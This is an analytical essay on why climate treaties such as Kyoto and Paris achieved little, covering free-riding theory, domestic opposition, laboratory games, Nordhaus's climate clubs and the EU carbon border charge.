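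Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler had used a similar method two years earlier, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2017), and found very little evidence that Kyoto had reduced emissions in the main countries with caps. One likely reason for the disagreement is that good twins are hard to construct. The United States was one of the few rich countries without a cap, so a twin for Germany or Japan has to include countries with very different economies, and the result can depend heavily on which countries a researcher chooses.

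To find out where the emissions had gone, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr's *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012) compared 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. It measured both the emissions inside each country and its carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making its imports and excludes those from making its exports. Simply comparing countries with and without emissions caps would be misleading, because countries that expected to cut emissions anyway were more likely to accept caps. The study therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept them. Governments that favor international treaties tend to both join the court and accept caps, but court membership itself shouldn't affect a country's emissions.

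They found that Kyoto reduced emissions inside members' borders by about 7 per cent, the same figure as Maamoun's, but had no effect on members' carbon footprints, because members were importing more of the goods they had stopped making. In a later paper, they found that the treaty raised the carbon content of members' imports from countries without caps by about 8 per cent.

If that is right, the treaty moved emissions without reducing them. But China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, just before most members ratified Kyoto, and its exports grew rapidly for reasons unrelated to climate policy. Aichele and Felbermayr allowed for general trends in trade, but they may not have removed all of this effect. The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from that of the European Union's own carbon market, which began in 2005 and might have existed without Kyoto.

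Even the most favourable estimate, a 7 per cent cut in emissions by the countries that kept their caps, is small on a global scale. Those countries produced roughly a fifth of the world's greenhouse gases, so the cut lowered the world total by about 1.4 per cent. Global emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, enough to offset the cut in less than a year.

### The Paris approach

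In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a successor to Kyoto that would have binding caps. The Paris Agreement, which they adopted in 2015, instead has each country, rich or poor, write its own climate plan (a "nationally determined contribution") and submit a new one every five years. Each plan is supposed to go further than the last. Countries report their progress under common rules, and every five years they hold a "global stocktake" to compare their combined efforts with the goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C.

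The Paris Agreement requires countries to submit plans, but they have no legal duty to meet the targets in them. Countries that don't follow the procedures are dealt with by a committee, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The agreement was designed this way partly because of the US Senate. President Obama could join without a Senate vote because the agreement contained no binding emissions targets.

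Barrett's three requirements for a climate treaty are participation, enforcement and deep cuts. Paris achieves participation by giving up enforcement and letting each government decide how much to cut. The argument for this trade is that Kyoto's legal force had achieved very little. Its caps bound only countries willing to accept them, and by its second period those countries produced a small and shrinking share of the world's emissions. Paris brought in China, India and nearly every other country. If governments publish plans and have to defend them every five years, voters, investors and other governments can press them to do more. Early plans may also create industries that make later ones cheaper, as happened with CFC substitutes.

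Some evidence supports this view. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected warming of 3 to 3.5 °C by 2100, and its latest projection on current policies is 2.8 °C. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP thinks the agreement played a key role in this improvement and in the growth of renewable energy. Solar and wind power have expanded faster than the most optimistic forecasts of a decade ago.

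It is harder to say how much of this Paris caused. Nearly every country joined, so there are few non-members to compare with members. The price of solar panels was already falling quickly before 2015, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. Paris may have encouraged governments to buy more of them, but governments that install solar panels because they are cheaper than coal don't need a treaty to do so.

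The pledge system itself has not worked well. About 95 per cent of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new plans, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, a news report on that year's assessment. Only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the end of September, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. These parties produced about 63 per cent of global emissions. If most countries can ignore a deadline without consequences, they may also break the much more expensive promises in their plans.

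### The emissions gap in 2026

Every year, UNEP measures the gap between countries' pledges and the Paris goals. In its 2026 report, it concludes that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5 °C of warming. UNEP now measures progress against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and returns to about 1.5 °C by 2100. The figures below show emissions cuts from 2025 levels and come from UNEP's summary, republished in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

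| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Path that keeps warming below 2 °C | 11% | 24% |
| Path that returns to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Even if countries kept every promise, including those that depend on foreign aid, their emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the 1.5 °C path and 6 billion tonnes above the 2 °C path. The 1.5 °C path also relies on removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

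Even if countries fully delivered their pledges, the world would still warm by 2.6 °C, according to Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated 2.3 to 2.5 °C. UNEP attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. The pledges that countries submitted during that year made almost no difference.

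The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Emissions have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, less than half the earlier rate. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. This mixed result is unsurprising, since the Paris Agreement lets each country decide how much to do, but it also shows that dozens of countries have cut emissions without any treaty forcing them to.

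More recent figures cover only carbon dioxide. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4 per cent fall in emissions from fossil fuels in 2026. Part of the fall comes from the growth of solar and wind power, and part from the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. Emissions are falling in China, the United States and the European Union but rising by 4.4 per cent in India. But fires and forest loss in Southeast Asia have increased, so total carbon dioxide emissions will still rise, from 42.8 billion to 43.3 billion tonnes. Some of the researchers involved warn that one year's fall does not yet mean that fossil emissions have peaked.

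### The American exit and the Antalya conference

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after the Trump administration gave notice. It had first left in November 2020 and rejoined under President Biden three months later. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* puts the effect of the second withdrawal on projected warming at about 0.1 °C.

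The United States faced no penalty for leaving the Paris Agreement, just as Canada faced none for leaving Kyoto. A penalty might have kept the United States from joining in the first place, and the loose rules made it easy to return in 2021. But when a large emitter can join or leave after each election, other governments have little assurance that their own cuts will be matched, and companies have even less assurance about the rules that will apply over the life of a power station.

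The next annual conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late. It was the longest in the history of the talks. The Turkish and Australian hosts proposed an overall political agreement, the "Antalya pact", but it collapsed in the final hours. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the text, which did not clearly mention reducing fossil fuels.

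Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU instead. They write for the Third World Network, which sides with developing countries. In their account, many developing countries were ready to accept the pact even though it offered them little money, but the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. The two accounts differ on who was unreasonable, but in both, one large group could stop everyone else.

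The pact would not have bound any country to cut emissions, so its failure matters less than the headlines suggested. Governments also failed to agree on their programme for faster emissions cuts or on guidance about what national plans should contain, which may be more serious. The Paris agreement has no penalties, so it depends on plans that outsiders can compare and criticise.

The conference did settle 36 other items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. One of them moves the Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries cope with climate change, out of the Kyoto system so that it serves only the Paris Agreement. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35 per cent of final energy consumption from electricity by 2035. Groups like this don't need everyone's consent, but they leave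 out the countries least willing to act.

### Bad treaties or a harder problem?

Barrett thinks Kyoto's design did a great deal of damage. Its caps lasted five years, while a coal plant lasts 40 or 50, so a company deciding what to build in 2005 could not know whether any limit would apply after 2012. The ozone treaty's limits never expire, and Barrett argues that their real purpose was to change technology, not to hit a particular number in a particular year. Kyoto also counted only the emissions inside a country's borders, so a member could meet its target by importing steel instead of making it. The ozone treaty counts imports towards a country's consumption.

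Negotiators could probably have avoided some of these mistakes by setting caps that lasted longer, giving Russia and Ukraine fewer permits and writing tighter rules for HFC-23 credits. Kyoto would then have come closer to delivering the cuts it promised, but those cuts were very small. As Barrett points out, global emissions would have kept rising even if every country had joined and complied perfectly.

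Other apparent design flaws were symptoms of the problem. The US Senate objected that developing countries had no emissions caps, but Barrett thinks China and India joined only because they had none. The Montreal Protocol got past this kind of deadlock by giving developing countries extra time and paying their additional costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to its fund by July 2007. Doing the same for climate would cost much more because energy is a much larger business than refrigerants. In Antalya, governments couldn't agree on a proposed $120 billion target for helping poor countries adapt to climate change, and that figure doesn't include the cost of replacing their power stations.

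A trade ban would also have been much harder to design. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but they can't tell how much carbon was emitted to make a product by inspecting it. Almost every product takes fossil energy to make, and two identical steel beams from the same country can differ greatly in emissions, depending on how the factories got their electricity. Members of the ozone treaty gave up on restricting goods based on how they were made, even for a handful of chemicals. Carbon charges at the border face the same difficulty.

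A government also gains less from cutting its own greenhouse gas emissions than from protecting the ozone layer, and the gain comes later. UNEP estimates that five years of global emissions at current levels raise peak warming by about 0.1 °C. A country that produces 2 per cent of those emissions could therefore stop emitting for five years and lower the peak by only about 0.002 °C. It would pay immediately, but most of the benefit would go to other countries, decades later. Barrett notes that ozone loss harms every country, whereas gradual warming helps some and hurts others, although a catastrophe such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would harm most of them.

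HFCs provide the best evidence of what treaty design can do, because both the Kyoto and Montreal Protocols have covered them. Kyoto grouped these gases with carbon dioxide, and factories made large profits from destroying HFC-23. In 2008 Barrett suggested that a separate agreement modelled on Montreal would control such gases better. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol itself through the Kigali Amendment, and world production has since peaked. Since the chemicals were the same, a good deal of the improvement is due to the change of treaty.

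But HFCs are also the part of the climate problem most like ozone depletion. A limited number of factories make them, and the companies that own those factories often once made CFCs and can sell the replacements for HFCs. A better treaty would probably have achieved more on carbon dioxide than Kyoto did, but governments would still have had to agree to replace the power stations, furnaces and vehicles that run on coal, oil and gas, many of them before they wore out.

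## Was free riding the real obstacle to climate policy?

Barrett, Harstad and Sunstein all treat climate change as a problem between countries, each of which would like the others to pay. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, the political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that this diagnosis is much more popular than the evidence warrants. They think the main fight over climate policy is within countries, between the people who gain from it and the people who lose.

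Aklin and Mildenberger test two predictions of free-riding theory. The first is that countries should match one another, doing more when others do more and less when others do less. The second is that little should happen until a treaty deals with free riding. They checked both against quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and concluded that the record supports neither. Governments adopt climate policies "regardless of what other countries do", they write, and with or without a treaty.

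Some governments have adopted climate policies without waiting for others to act. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden did so in 1991, before there was any climate treaty. When the United States rejected Kyoto, the European Union ratified it anyway and opened its own carbon market. In 2025, as the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement, Norway promised to cut its emissions by at least 70 per cent from 1990 levels by 2035, according to USC Dornsife's *Trump's words aren't stopping many countries from setting higher climate goals*. Norway also plans to remain a major exporter of oil and gas.

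However, some governments have made climate action conditional on what others do. The European Community proposed a conditional carbon tax, and in 2010 the EU offered to raise its target from 20 to 30 per cent if others also acted. According to *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023), more than 120 countries have made promises under the Paris Agreement that depend on foreign money or policies.

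Many cases fit both the free-riding theory and the domestic-conflict theory. Robert Byrd's Senate resolution against a treaty that capped only rich countries' emissions looks like a textbook complaint about free riders, but Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state, and may have wanted no treaty at all. Aklin and Mildenberger accept that the two theories are often "observationally equivalent", but object that researchers kept attributing outcomes to free riding when domestic conflict explained the same facts.

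### What does free riding predict?

In *Comment: Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply that standard models of collective action make neither prediction. If they are right, the tests can't count against those models.

A free rider may still cut some of its emissions. Barrett's simplest model leaves out this possibility because each country in it either cuts its emissions or doesn't. Suppose instead that each of ten countries can choose how much to cut, and that every unit cut is worth 1 to each country. A country's first unit costs it 0.1, its second 0.2, and so on. A government that cares only about its own country will cut 10 units even without a treaty, because the tenth costs exactly what it is worth at home. But each unit is worth 10 to the ten countries together, so each of them should cut 100. All ten countries have a climate policy, but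 because of free riding they make only a tenth of the cuts they should.

The same example shows that countries needn't match one another's cuts, since each cuts 10 units no matter what the others do. If further cuts become less valuable as the climate gets safer, a country will cut less when others cut more. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick 2025) describes this as the usual assumption in the field.

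In repeated games, countries match each other's efforts because each threatens to stop cooperating if the others cheat, but only if those threats work. A lack of matching may therefore mean that countries never solved the free-riding problem.

Disagreement within countries is also compatible with free riding between them, a point Melnick credits to Kennard and Schnakenberg. If a coal lobby persuades a government to cut only 4 units instead of 10, the government is still ignoring what its cuts are worth to everyone else.

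Aklin and Mildenberger stood by their position in a reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). As the title indicates, they think the theory's defenders still lack positive evidence for it. Kennard and Schnakenberg seem to be right on the narrow question of what the models predict. But if free riding is compatible with early carbon taxes, as their defence implies, then thirty years of disappointing climate policy don't do much to confirm the theory, since a strong coal lobby would produce disappointing policy too. There is little other evidence because, as Harstad notes, the world has had essentially two climate agreements to study, Kyoto and Paris.

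### Do countries respond to one another?

Melnick tested the free-riding assumption using climate laws that 199 countries and the EU passed between 1990 and 2024. In an average year, about a third of these governments passed at least one. When the number of laws in the rest of the world doubled, a country's chance of passing one the following year rose by roughly 19 percentage points. Policy strictness followed the same pattern. When other countries' average score on an OECD scale of 0 to 6 rose by one point, a country's own score was about 0.9 points higher a year later.

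In *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, Rowan (2025) found a similar pattern in national targets. Countries strengthened their targets more at the 2021 Glasgow conference if their closest political partners had set strong ones under the Paris Agreement.

These results suggest that countries move together, which Aklin and Mildenberger doubted and the simple free-riding model rules out. Rowan thinks the Paris Agreement encouraged countries to cooperate if others did. Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from one another. A country that sees its neighbours investing heavily in clean energy may conclude that the investment pays.

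Another explanation is that governments were responding to the same events. If solar panels become cheaper or scientists publish an alarming report, many governments may pass laws within a few years of each other without paying attention to their neighbours. Melnick allows for a separate trend in each country, but a steady trend can't capture a sudden shock. He also warns against reading the correlations as cause and effect.

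### A fight over assets

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) gives the most developed account of the domestic fight over climate policy. It distinguishes climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, coal plants and cattle farms, which lose value when governments restrict emissions, from climate-vulnerable assets, such as beach houses and fisheries, which lose value when governments don't.

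The more an asset is worth, the more political power its owners have, partly because they can afford lobbyists and partly because governments hesitate to harm a big industry. Each success or failure in climate policy therefore makes another more likely. Closing a coal plant leaves fewer people to fight the next restriction, while blocking a restriction helps the industry keep the wealth that gives it political power.

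Some owners can switch sides. Car companies that expect to make money from electric vehicles now support rules they used to resist, and an investment fund can quickly sell its oil shares. Switching is much harder for a place like Bełchatów, a Polish town of 60,000 people whose coal mine and power plants directly employ 8,000 of them. The town's logo is an "on" button. People there stand to lose more than income, which is why Colgan and colleagues call the politics "existential".

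The best evidence offered against the free-riding explanation is Saudi Arabia, which worked to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5 °C goal. A free rider wants other countries to cut their emissions, but Saudi Arabia has reason to stop anyone from cutting, because cuts anywhere reduce the value of its oil. In Barrett's model every cut benefits every country, so no country would try to prevent one.

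The theory is less convincing about the supporters of climate policy. Suppose that owners of Florida beach houses controlled American climate policy. American cuts alone would do little to protect their houses, so they would still need China and India to act. Free riding would still be a problem because they would prefer that someone else paid. A solar panel manufacturer is a more dependable supporter because it profits from its own government's policy even if other countries do nothing.

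### Pledges with conditions attached

If voters worry about free riders, they should be more willing to support climate policy when a foreign country offers to do more if others do the same. Aklin and colleagues tested this in October 2021, just before the Glasgow conference, with more than 1,000 people in each of ten countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil.

The researchers told each person that scientists thought countries needed to cut emissions by 30 per cent on average by 2030, and asked what that person's own country should pledge. Later they described a foreign country's pledge, which they had set according to the person's first answer, and asked again. The table shows what happened for a person who had first answered 40 per cent.

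| Foreign pledge | Effect on the cut people wanted at home, compared with a flat 40% pledge |
|---|---|
| 30% | Lower |
| 30%, plus 10% if others agree to the same | Lower |
| 40%, plus 10% if others agree to the same | No increase |
| 50% | Slightly higher |

The conditional offers did not make people more ambitious, and only a larger unconditional promise did. This result excludes Germany because of a coding error. In a second experiment, people chose which of two developing countries should get climate aid. They usually favoured countries whose promises were fully unconditional over those that made part of the same promise depend on aid, unless the unconditional part was already large.

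In the third experiment, on pledges by respondents' own countries, people preferred firm pledges to conditional ones when ambition was low. At the highest levels of ambition, making the last 10 points conditional on other countries raised support by around 5 percentage points. People seem willing to do what they consider their share whatever others do, and to want reciprocity only for efforts beyond it.

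Aklin and colleagues conclude that the public cares less about what other countries do than researchers commonly assume. The first experiment doesn't fit this conclusion very well, since people wanted less climate action at home after reading about a weak foreign pledge. But this looks more like a sense of fairness than free riding, because a strict free rider would respond to a weak pledge by doing the same as before, or more.

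Survey respondents could also choose 40 per cent without paying anything. The researchers mentioned that cuts "can be expensive" but didn't give a price. The results of laboratory games are gloomier. The Max Planck Society's *'Extortionate' free riders undermine climate protection* reports that around 40 per cent of players persistently leave the effort to others. Neither kind of study observes governments, which have to deal with lobbies as well as voters.

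### Penalties or compensation

The dispute matters because the two diagnoses call for different remedies. If free riding is the obstacle, the remedy is to make it expensive for countries to stay out of an agreement, for example with a trade penalty.

If domestic losers are the obstacle, the tariff penalty may fall on the wrong companies. Tariffs hurt a country's exporters, but the company blocking the policy may be a coal producer that sells only at home. The tariff then works only if the exporters have more influence than the coal producer. A government might do better to pay the losers. Colgan and colleagues use the example of the British Parliament, which paid slave owners when it abolished slavery. But owners who expect a better offer later have a reason to hold out.

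The other option is to outvote them. In *Focus Less on Collective Action, More on Delayed Benefits and Concentrated Opponents*, Parson recommends starting where fossil fuel companies are weak, designing policies that split the industry, and tying emission cuts to benefits that people notice right away.

Cheap substitutes help under either diagnosis. They give the losers something else to sell, and once a cut costs a country less than it gains from that cut, the cut is worth making even if no other country joins in.

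Under the free-riding diagnosis, the ozone treaty succeeded because it changed what governments could gain by staying out. The trade ban penalized countries that left the cuts to others, and the Multilateral Fund made joining worthwhile for poorer countries. Wagner's evidence on the timing of ratifications supports this reading.

If the domestic diagnosis is right, the Montreal Protocol succeeded because few stood to lose from it, and some of those who did could switch sides. DuPont and ICI, for example, could sell the replacements for CFCs. The treaty's fund bought new equipment for factory owners who might otherwise have fought it. On this view, the trade ban mattered largely because it gave the makers of substitutes the prospect of a world market.

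### Telling the two apart

The Montreal Protocol's rules for the pesticide methyl bromide were much the same as for CFCs, but different domestic groups stood to lose, and the result was different too, with American farmers winning years of exemptions. This favours the view that domestic politics, rather than free riding, was the real obstacle to climate policy, though it is a single case.

The opposite test would hold domestic interests fixed and change the penalty for free riding. For example, trading partners might threaten a tariff on a country with a powerful coal industry. If the country soon adopted a carbon price even though the industry was as strong as before, free riding would look like the bigger obstacle. If the government accepted the tariff and protected its coal companies, domestic interests would look like the bigger one.

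Another question is whether governments make even the emissions cuts that would benefit their own countries on balance. Free riding explains why a country ignores benefits to foreigners, but not why it passes up benefits to its own citizens. Nor does it explain why governments subsidise fossil fuel production, which costs taxpayers money and increases emissions. These subsidies are strong evidence that domestic politics blocks cuts before free riding does. It is hard to tell at what point free riding becomes the obstacle, because estimates of how much one country gains from avoiding a tonne of emissions vary so much.

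Some researchers combine the two accounts. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, attributes the failure of international cooperation to fossil fuel producers, whose losses from climate policy are large and concentrated. This is plausible, but removing the producers' influence wouldn't be enough. In the example with ten countries, buying off the coal lobby would raise a country's cuts from 4 units to 10, but raising them to 100 would still take a treaty.

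## Do trade penalties and payments work for other global problems?

The ozone treaty penalized countries that stayed out with a trade ban and helped poorer members with a fund, and it succeeded. But ozone may have been an easy problem, so one success is weak evidence that either tool would work on other problems.

### A review of 224 studies

The broadest evidence is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, and his colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 statistical studies of treaties' effects. Only about 82 gave enough detail to pool their results. The team analysed 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

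The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, so the team compared them by converting each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how imprecise the estimate is). If a treaty seems to have cut pollution by 6 per cent, with a standard error of 2 per cent, Z is 3. A cut of 0.6 per cent with a standard error of 0.2 per cent also gives 3. An effect with a high Z is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small.

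Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended. Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Child labour even increased in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help. A treaty counted as having enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which is a concern for the Paris Agreement because it relies on oversight and transparency. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. A likely reason is that a government can punish a trading partner on its own by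 restoring a tariff on that partner's goods, but it can't withhold a stable climate from a single country.

Treaties also seemed to have larger effects when researchers measured from signing rather than ratification. Poirier suggests that the negotiations themselves change behaviour, but governments may also sign treaties when they are already about to do so.

The review covers a tiny fraction of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, so it doesn't prove that other treaties achieve nothing. Researchers also can't compare members with current non-members when every country has joined a treaty, as with the Montreal Protocol. A more serious problem with the finding on enforcement is that governments choose which treaties to enforce.

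Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, argue that the United States backs enforcement when it would change other countries' behaviour a lot and its own very little. Since major countries can usually veto a penalty during negotiations, the treaties that end up with penalties may be ones that powerful countries already meant to obey. On Sunstein's figures, the ozone treaty fits this description, because the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs on its own and gained far more when others joined. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, found the same selection problem in research on compliance, which is often high because governments write treaties that require little of them.

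The bias could also run the other way. Countries don't add penalties to a treaty that none of them wants to break, so treaties with enforcement may deal with harder problems. Penalties may therefore work better than the review suggests. Researchers can avoid this bias in a laboratory by assigning the rules themselves.

### Games with a shared target

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they all risked losing what they had left.

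A student who paid €2 every round would keep €20 if the group succeeded. The table compares the three levels of risk that Milinski's team tested, with ten groups at each.

| Risk of losing everything | Expected payoff per student if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10 per cent are unsurprising, since the students did better by keeping their money and taking the risk. At 90 per cent they had a strong incentive to reach the target, but half the groups still failed. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a later study that repeated this version of the game and compared it with one in which players started with unequal sums. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most of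 Milinski's groups missed the target by a small margin, so those students gave up most of the money needed and still faced the risk.

Milinski's students knew the target. In 2012 Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know it. They put people in groups of ten and let each person contribute up to 20 chips. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip contributed paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group's total fell below the target, everyone lost €15.

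When the threshold was 150 chips, the ten players could each give 15, at a cost of €6 each. If the other nine did so, a player who held back one chip would save €1 and lose €15, so nobody had a reason to cheat.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Above 100, each extra chip lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. With the 5-cent payment, a player who spent €1 got back 20 cents while the group as a whole got €2, so the players were again in a prisoner's dilemma.

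The participants behaved much as the theory predicts. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes this and similar experiments. Groups that know the threshold can usually stay on the safe side of it, but when it is uncertain, "coordination collapses, and catastrophe is all but guaranteed". Even then, people contribute more than they do when there is no threshold.

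Better science could help, but only if it greatly narrowed the threshold's possible range. With these payoffs, a player has a selfish reason to spend the last €1 only if that range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in a 2014 experiment and found a similarly sharp dividing line. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. Halving the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore have changed very little.

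### Linking issues and shaming free riders

In 2002 Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck had players alternate between two games. In the first they could pay into a common fund, and in the second they could give money to individual players whose records they could see. Contributions to the fund stayed high as long as players expected more rounds of the second game, because people who gave nothing to the fund risked receiving nothing in the second game. Once players knew there would be no more of those rounds, contributions quickly fell to almost nothing.

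Linking a public good to trade works the same way, because countries get a private benefit only if they help supply a shared one. But the players saved money by refusing to help a free rider, whereas a country that restricts trade usually loses something too. Such losses raise the tipping point, and a higher tipping point made coordination harder in Barrett and Dannenberg's trade experiment.

The Paris Agreement depends on shaming, which is cheaper than a trade penalty. In an experiment published in 2016, Barrett and Dannenberg imitated the Paris process by having players review one another's pledges and contributions. The reviews led groups to set higher targets and pledge more, but had little effect on how much they contributed.

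In 2022, the political scientists Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz published somewhat more encouraging results from American surveys about the Paris Agreement. Criticism from foreign countries made Americans more supportive of compliance. The criticism worked best when the United States had kept part of its promise and less well when it had done nothing, so shaming seems least useful against countries that have done nothing, which need it most. Even a country that had partly complied could blunt the criticism by offering excuses.

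Talking can help people who already want to cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment in which players who could tell one another how they felt about the game and its prospects did better, but committed free riders ignored the messages.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a much harsher remedy. Each member of his club would charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide, such as $25 a tonne, through a tax or a permit market. Members would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club, however cleanly the goods were made. The tariff is meant to get countries to join, so it doesn't need to match the carbon in each product.

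Nordhaus's example is the United States deciding whether to join a club of all the other rich countries. The carbon price is $25, and the figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

A tariff makes joining clearly better for the United States, which could otherwise stay out, avoid $11.6 billion in costs, and still get most of the climate benefits.

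Nordhaus then simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions at four carbon prices and at tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. The table gives some of the results.

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff | Members, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, unstable |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, unstable |

When Nordhaus started his simulations with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, the group fell apart every time. He concluded that Kyoto "was doomed from the start".

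A small tariff works well at a carbon price of $25 and hardly at all at $100. In the model, a country that charges four times as much for carbon cuts four times as much, and the cuts cost about sixteen times as much in total. The tariff harms an outsider equally at any carbon price, so at $100 most countries would rather pay it than make the cuts. This is another example of Barrett's paradox that cooperation is hardest to sustain where the damage is greatest. The club would suit a problem that countries can solve with moderate effort.

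Nordhaus is also wary of payments between countries. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can rewrite the deal, two of them can take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Any new split can be overturned the same way. He therefore leaves payments out of the model, though he would excuse the poorest countries from membership. The ozone treaty's fund has nevertheless lasted since 1990, perhaps partly because it pays for the extra costs of complying, which gives countries less to fight over than an open-ended share of the gains.

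### Retaliation and trade law

The club's large rewards depend on the assumption that outsiders won't retaliate. Of the $44.1 billion that the United States gains by joining, $36.7 billion comes from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. Without that money, the United States would gain $7.4 billion, which foreign tariffs on American exports could eliminate.

Barrett and Dannenberg expect outsiders to retaliate, but recent experience is mixed. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners by far more than Nordhaus proposed. China and Canada retaliated, while the European Union, Japan and Britain did not, although the EU had prepared countermeasures. A big importer can apparently raise tariffs sharply without retaliation, at least from allies that depend on it for their defence.

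The legal objection is harder to answer. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from charging one member higher tariffs than another, or from exceeding the tariff limits they have agreed to. Nordhaus admits that his tariff would clash with existing law, and he proposes amending the law to permit the tariff and ban retaliation. But an amendment to those two rules takes effect only if every WTO member accepts it, so any member facing the penalty could block it. Three-quarters of the members could instead grant a waiver, which they would have to review every year.

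Nordhaus also concedes that the club raises a question of justice. South Africa and a group of former Soviet states lose most often in his simulations because their economies rely heavily on coal and other carbon-intensive production. South Africa would prefer a carbon price of $9 a tonne, compared with $38 for the EU. A poor country that did little to cause climate change could reasonably object if richer countries chose the price and enforced it against that country.

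### Europe's carbon border charge

Since 1 January 2026, importers have owed the EU a charge on the carbon emitted in making steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge follows the price of permits in the EU's carbon market, and importers can subtract any carbon price the producer paid at home. They pay by buying certificates, starting in February 2027 for their 2026 imports.

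The charge will grow slowly because European factories still get most of their permits free, and the EU reduces the charge on imports to match. An importer buying from a foreign factory whose emissions match the EU's benchmark will pay for 2.5 per cent of those emissions in 2026, 48.5 per cent in 2030 and all of them from 2034. If such a factory emits 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel and a permit costs €80, the charge per tonne of steel will rise from €3 in 2026 to €120 in 2034.

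Nordhaus expected charges of this kind to do little to recruit countries, because most emissions come from producing goods and electricity that are not exported. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, for example, so a carbon charge on those exports would barely affect American coal plants. A country can also limit the charge by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

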